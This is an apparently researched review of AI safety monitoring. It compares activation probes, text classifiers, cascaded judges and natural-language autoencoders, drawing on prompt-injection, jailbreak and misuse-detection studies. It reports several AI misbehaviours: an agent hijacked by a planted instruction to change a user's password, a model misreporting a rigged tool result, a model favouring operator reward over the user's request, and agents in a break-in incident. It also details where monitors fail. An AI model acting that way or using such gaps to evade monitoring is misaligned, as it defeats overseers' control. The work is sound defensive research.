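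The judgment at the end of the request depends less on the model's decision, but text classifiers made it about as well. With 2,000 training examples of each kind, a linear probe at that position had an AUROC of 0.809. Two classifiers that used a separate small language model's numerical summary of the text scored 0.794 and 0.811. Llama Guard 3, a safety model not trained on these examples, also scored 0.811.

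There were two exceptions. The linear probe's AUROC on harmful requests with a persuasive justification was 0.11 higher than the matching text classifier's, and it was higher in all 15 models. Trained probes were also much better at not flagging harmless requests that merely sounded alarming, such as a request for synonyms for "murder" to use in an essay. With the threshold set on those requests, the probes caught about 50 percentage points more of the harmful requests than the model's refusals. But at that threshold, the linear probe also flagged 59% of harmless requests written in the style of an attack, compared with 4% for the model's refusals.

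Mishra and colleagues tested fairly simple probes, each applied at a single position before the reply, so these results don't settle how well a streaming probe like the one for Beam would perform.

### Do the original activations matter?

Text classifiers often perform about as well as probes, but the original computation may still contain something that would help a monitor able to use it. Oldfield and colleagues address this in the experiment described earlier, which compares monitors of the same design on original and altered conversations.

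On the main task, which involved hints, AUROC was at most 0.014 higher than with the strongest altered version, and the gain was statistically significant for three of the four models. On the task with instructions planted in proposed code changes, which used two models, the gain was about 0.01. The effect is consistent but small, and few operators would choose a monitor because of it.

It was larger in cases where paraphrasing the question would have changed the model's answer without the hint. These made up about 17% of the test set for Qwen3-14B. The model was probably close to switching answers, so small details of the computation mattered. All the monitors did worse on these cases, but those with the original computations did best on average for all four models, often by a clear margin. The gap between the model's scores for its two answers was a strong predictor overall, but its AUROC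 was as much as 0.275 lower in these cases.

Oldfield and colleagues also ran a forecasting test with Qwen3-14B. The monitor received a conversation without any hint and had to predict whether a given hint would have changed the answer. Access to the original computations again improved the predictions. The model had not yet seen the hint, so the monitor could not have been detecting its reaction to one. This is some of the better evidence that activations contain information about what a model is inclined to do. However, the behaviour was a choice between two letters. The monitors on altered conversations also had activations, so the result doesn't show how a trained text classifier would have compared.

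### When activations know more than the text reader

Even strong monitors that read the text can miss a coming action, as in an example from Jia and colleagues. A planted instruction told a banking agent to change the user's password. Halfway through its reasoning, the agent had concluded only that the user's request was unclear, and had not mentioned a password or the planted text. It then changed the password, and did so again in all four continuations from that point. Six monitors that read the reasoning, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8, gave this case scores near zero.

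The decision was apparently settled before any of these readers could find it, and a probe should be most valuable in that situation. In the experiment, a different method caught it by letting the agent continue several times in a simulated environment and having a judge read the resulting tool calls. This method was also more accurate on average. In the settings that allowed a comparison, its AUROC was within 0.02 of the best possible at that stage of the reasoning, compared with 0.07 for a probe and 0.09 for the same judge reading the reasoning. But unlike a probe, it requires several extra runs of the agent at every check.

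Fayyazi and colleagues compared the AUROC of internal and text monitors at several moments in the same runs. Just after an agent read the fact that would decide whether an action was authorised, the internal monitor beat a trained text classifier by 0.034 and a model reading the agent's reasoning by 0.065. But its AUROC was only 0.580, so none of the three predicted well at that point. Two actions before the violation, while the agent was writing out its plan, text monitoring was ahead by 0.05. Just before the decisive call, the internal monitor reached 0.941, level with the text classifier and slightly behind the model reading the reasoning.

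The internal monitor had a much larger advantage when the written reasoning was uninformative. In one test, the agent was told to leave permissions out of its reasoning, and the internal monitor's AUROC was 0.88, against 0.65 for the model that read the reasoning. This is the best evidence in these studies that the internal monitor has an advantage a better text reader might not easily remove, because the written reasoning left out the relevant thoughts. A similar argument applies when privacy rules keep the monitor from reading the agent's documents, although a probe would need testing under those conditions.

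Some researchers already propose to act on such signals. *Your Agent is More Brittle Than You Think* (2026) describes a circuit breaker that halts an agent before a harmful action. It reads activations just after the agent receives a tool's reply, which worked better than reading them at the agent's function call. Its training examples are pairs of normal and hijacked runs. A probe trained on such pairs can learn to detect commitment to the harmful action only if the agent also read the planted instruction in the normal run and resisted it.

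Describing activations in words does not yet remove the need for this kind of training. A natural language autoencoder is a pair of models, one that describes an activation in text and one that reconstructs the activation from the description. When Sinha trained a classifier on such descriptions of the attacked runs, it predicted obedience with an AUROC of 0.570, compared with 0.853 for the probe on the activations themselves. Using three descriptions per activation raised the classifier's AUROC to 0.704. Some descriptions were also clearly invented, including one about a savings balance in a case about a yoga class. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a similar loss with three methods of describing activations. A linear probe could find information about a hint, but none of the methods put that information into words that a monitor could use. For now,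 an operator who wants to forecast behaviour from activations needs labelled runs from the same model, including many in which it met the danger and behaved well.

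## Can an internal signal and an output monitor share the work?

A probe that is not accurate enough to block outputs on its own may still be accurate enough to choose which outputs a language model judge should read. In this arrangement, called a cascade, the probe scores every output and the judge reviews only the ones it flags. A false alarm from the probe then leads to one extra review instead of interrupting a user, so operators can set the probe's threshold much lower than if it worked alone.

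### What a cascade catches and what it costs

Take the invented service again, with 10 harmful outputs among 100,000 and a judge that flags 90% of harmful outputs and 1% of harmless ones. Suppose a probe in front of the judge flags 95% of the harmful outputs and 5% of the harmless ones. The judge then reads about 5,009 outputs a day. If e is the share of outputs that the probe passes on,

cost per output = cost of probe + e × cost of judge

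The probe costs almost nothing, so the cascade costs about a twentieth as much as having the judge read everything.

The system blocks an output only if both monitors flag it, so

combined recall = probe's recall × judge's recall on what the probe flagged

If the judge catches 90% of the harmful outputs it receives, the combined recall is 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5%. Even a perfect judge couldn't raise it above 95%, because the judge never receives the outputs that the probe missed. With a probe that caught only 60%, the limit would be 60%. Lowering the probe's threshold raises this limit but also increases the number of outputs the judge has to read.

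Requiring both monitors to flag an output lowers recall but also greatly reduces false alarms. If the two monitors' errors are independent, both flag 5% × 1% = 0.05% of harmless outputs, or 50 a day, compared with 1,000 for the judge alone. About 15% of alerts are then real, up from 0.9%.

A cascade also makes the timing condition easier to meet. Only the probe has to run before the output is released, because a flagged output can be held until the judge finishes. If the judge takes half a second and the probe flags 5% of outputs, the average delay across all outputs is 0.025 seconds, although users whose outputs are flagged wait the full half second.

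### When both monitors make the same mistakes

Independence is a generous assumption. A lesson on computer security that looks like an attack to the probe may look like one to the judge too. If the monitors' error rates are a and b, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the chance that both are wrong about the same output is

a × b + ρ × √(a(1 − a) × b(1 − b))

The table shows the effect of a moderate correlation. It also covers a different arrangement, in which both monitors read everything and either can block an output. This arrangement takes as much compute as using the judge alone.

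| | Independent errors | Correlated errors (ρ = 0.3) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recall, both must flag | 85.5% | 87.5% |
| False alarms a day, both must flag | 50 | 700 |
| Recall, either can flag | 99.5% | 97.5% |
| False alarms a day, either can flag | 5,950 | 5,300 |

In the cascade, correlated errors slightly raise recall, because the judge tends to catch the same harmful outputs as the probe. But they also produce 14 times as many false alarms as independent errors would, and the purpose of adding the judge was to remove false alarms. When either monitor can block an output, the pair misses five times as many harmful outputs as it would with independent errors.

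A probe and a text classifier may have less correlated errors than two text classifiers, since they work from different inputs. Cunningham and colleagues tested this on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to get dangerous information about weapons. The probe's ranking agreed less with a language-model classifier's ranking than two such classifiers' rankings agreed with each other. Averaging the probe's scores with the larger classifier's also stopped more attacks than averaging the two classifiers' scores, and took less compute. The team chose the weights on the test data, which makes the result look slightly better than it should, but equal weights did nearly as well. Because the exchanges were all attempted attacks, the comparison gives little evidence about whether the monitors share false alarms on ordinary traffic.

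### A cascade at Anthropic

Cunningham and colleagues first built a cascade from two language models. The screening model cost about a third as much to run as the reviewing model and passed about 10% of exchanges on to it. If reviewing one exchange costs 1, the cascade's average cost per exchange was 1/3 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43. Screening made up 77% of that, so a cheaper reviewing model would have saved little.

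They then replaced the screening model with a linear probe that reads every layer of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe passed on about 5.5% of exchanges, so the compute required fell to roughly 0.055, about an eighth of the previous total, which matches the reduction they report. The new system used about a fortieth of the compute of a single language model that checked every exchange.

In this version, the reviewing model does not simply overrule the probe. For exchanges that reach it, the system calculates

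final score = 0.55 × probe's score + 0.45 × reviewer's score

These are the scores before the sigmoid function, so they can be negative. If the probe gives 4 and the reviewer gives −6, the final score is −0.5, so the reviewer outweighs the probe. A reviewer score of −4 would not have brought the final score below zero.

For a month from 1 December 2025, Anthropic ran the system in a "shadow deployment", scoring real traffic without acting on it. The system would have refused 0.05% of queries. Some of those refusals would have been correct, so the rate of mistaken refusals was lower. The cascade with two language models, which uses more compute, had a slightly lower refusal rate of 0.036%.

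Testers paid to find weaknesses found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts against the new system, compared with five in 569,000 attempts against the earlier cascade. The new system's rate is lower, but even at the old rate, testers would find at most one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts about half the time. The result therefore gives no evidence that the probe weakened the system, but it doesn't prove that the probe strengthened it.

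The probe on its own nearly matched the larger classifier at stopping recorded attacks, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests. In that comparison, Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as stopped if the alarm came at any point in the response, which they acknowledge may make the defences look better than they are. It would do so if a user had read the dangerous part before the alarm.

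### Gemini and the very long prompt

Kramár and colleagues avoided late alarms by monitoring only inputs. Their probes check prompts sent to Gemini 2.5 Flash for requests for help with cyberattacks. The main difficulty was that Gemini accepts prompts of about a million tokens, and training a probe on prompts that long cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. The researchers therefore looked for probe designs that could be trained on short prompts and still work on long ones.

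The simplest probe averages its token scores, so a short harmful request in a long document barely changes the result. Suppose 50 tokens of a harmful request score 10 each and every other token scores −1. In a 500-token prompt the average is 0.1, but in a 900,000-token prompt it is −0.9994, almost the same as the −1 it would be without the request. An attention probe can give the request's tokens more weight, but the hundreds of thousands of other tokens can still outweigh them.

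MultiMax, one of the new designs, has several scoring heads and adds up the highest token score from each. Length no longer dilutes a harmful request, but a longer harmless prompt has more chances to produce a high score by accident. The design that Kramár and colleagues selected for further tests compromises by calculating a weighted average over every run of ten consecutive tokens and keeping the highest average.

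| Monitor | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Weighted error, all tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear probe, average | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
| MultiMax probe | 0.4% | 7.8% | 5.35% |
| Selected probe, best ten-token run | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.64% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 2.38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge | 6.1% | 0.7% | 2.04% |
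| Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge | 13.4% | 0.2% | 2.21% |

The weighted error counts false alarms on ordinary prompts ten times as heavily as missed attacks, so a monitor can have a low weighted error and still miss many attacks. The selected probe missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns, and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 14%. On one set of disguised attacks, the probe missed 2% and Flash missed 9%, while on another the probe missed 42% and Flash missed 21%. Neither monitor is reliable against a determined attacker, but their different weaknesses are a reason to combine them.

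The cascade for Gemini uses two thresholds. The system allows a prompt if the probe's score is below the lower one, blocks it if the score is above the upper one, and asks a language model about the rest. Its recall is

share of attacks above the upper threshold + share between the thresholds × judge's recall on those

Suppose 70 of 100 attacks score above the upper threshold, 25 fall in between and 5 score below the lower one. If the judge catches 80% of the middle group, the cascade catches 70 + 20 = 90 of the attacks. The judge can't catch the 5 below the lower threshold or correct a false alarm above the upper one, so the probe has to be reliable at both extremes.

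A cascade in which the probe passed some prompts to Flash had a lower weighted error than Flash alone, at roughly a fiftieth of the inference cost. The error was lowest when the probe passed on about 8% of prompts and rose when it passed on more, presumably because the probe was more accurate than Flash on the cases it was confident about. Pairing the probe with Flash also worked better than pairing it with the more expensive Gemini 2.5 Pro at every level of spending. The error bars are wide and mostly overlap, so the saving is much better established than the gain in accuracy. Google has since put misuse probes informed by this work into versions of Gemini that the public uses.

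### Turning activations into text

A probe can tell a judge that an output is suspicious, but not why. A natural language autoencoder, the tool that did poorly at predicting obedience in Sinha's tests, gives the judge something to read. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe how they build one at Anthropic. The model that writes the descriptions and the one that rebuilds the activations both start as copies of the monitored model. If h stands for the activations at one token and z for their description, training reduces the average of

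‖h − rebuilt(z)‖²

so the descriptions have to contain enough information to recover the original numbers. The finished pairs recovered 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations. But the training does not require a description to be true, or even readable. It reads like English mainly because both copies start by learning from summaries that Claude wrote of the texts.

Some descriptions have led to discoveries that researchers could check. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. The descriptions mentioned that other language long before the model switched to it, as if the user were secretly a native speaker. This led the researchers to training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the reply in the original language.

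In another test, a user asked the model for an odd number, while the operator's instructions showed that even numbers would earn a reward. The model usually gave an even number. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions of the model's activations, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference between them to the model's own activations. The model then gave odd numbers much more often, which suggests that the descriptions had captured something that influenced its choice.

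The details are much less reliable. According to *how robust are natural language autoencoders* (2026), claims from Anthropic's autoencoder for Opus 4.6 were plausible 64% of the time when they were about a text's theme, 28% when they named a person or thing, and 24% when they gave a detail. A judge that relied on such a description to identify the recipient of a payment would often be misled.

In a more worrying experiment from the same work, using Qwen 2.5 7B, the researchers trained one autoencoder from Claude's honest summaries and another from summaries that Claude had deliberately made false. The first recovered 70% of the variation in the activations and the second 68%, but 99.3% of the second one's claims were implausible. Even the first one's share of plausible claims fell from 21% to 7.6% during the main stage of training. The model was small and the training data limited, and Anthropic's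 larger version is clearly more truthful, but successful reconstruction is still not evidence that a description is true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading the descriptions for themes, giving more weight to claims that recur at neighbouring tokens, and confirming anything important by another method.

Descriptions also take time to write. In the Qwen experiment, each could be up to 150 tokens long, which would take three seconds to write at 50 tokens a second. Describing every token of a reply would mean writing up to 150 times as much text as the reply, so a live monitor could describe only a few tokens, perhaps those a probe had flagged.

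Anthropic used these descriptions to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) argues that it has become more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that read activations, because written reasoning may become less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If this trend continues, a judge that reads only text will have less evidence to use.

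### What a late signal can still do

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also describe a signal that would have left almost no time to act but helped to explain the model's behaviour. They gave Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculation tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. The descriptions referred to deception only at the misreported answer, not at any earlier token. The researchers concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy rather than planned to deceive. A separate analysis supported part of this account. It showed that the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool and relied on that answer more than on the tool's.

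Explaining an incident this way requires preparation. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, points out that METR's 91-page report on the Hugging Face break-in never mentions activations. The investigators had transcripts but could not run the main model involved, and OpenAI told them its own researchers couldn't either. Operators can usually recreate activations later from the model's weights and the exact text, so they need to keep both. However, METR found that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained some false material. Replaying such a transcript would produce activations for the altered text, so only activations saved at the time would show what the model originally computed.

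Developers can also use late signals to choose which conversations to review more closely. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Anthropic that asks Claude, after each response, to assess whether the request was potentially harmful, what kind of harm it involved and how urgently a person should review the conversation. This takes little compute because the server can reuse the model's stored computations for the conversation. With Claude Fable 5, the assessments flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labelled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

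These assessments are text, but a probe read at the end of a conversation could fill the same role. As in other cascades, recall would be limited: a stronger classifier that read only what Claude flagged would miss 22% of the cases it would otherwise find. Zhang and colleagues use self-assessment as an additional layer, and since June it has revealed large-scale misuse that their other methods had missed. Self-assessment is better suited to catching users who misuse a model than to catching a model with a harmful goal of its own, which might not give an honest assessment.

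A signal that comes too late to stop one step can still come in time to stop a later one. Henry quotes OpenAI's estimate that its monitor of written reasoning, which was not running during the Hugging Face incident, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. By then the agents would already have done something suspicious, but staff would have had plenty of time to stop them. The estimate is OpenAI's own and concerns a monitor that reads text, but an internal signal with the same delay would have left staff just as much time.

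Operators can also use a late alarm to decide when to start using a judge. Suppose an agent's task has 200 steps, and a probe raises an alarm just after step 12 has run. The host program can then hold each later action until a judge approves it. The judge is too late to stop step 12, but it can check the remaining 188 steps before they take effect.
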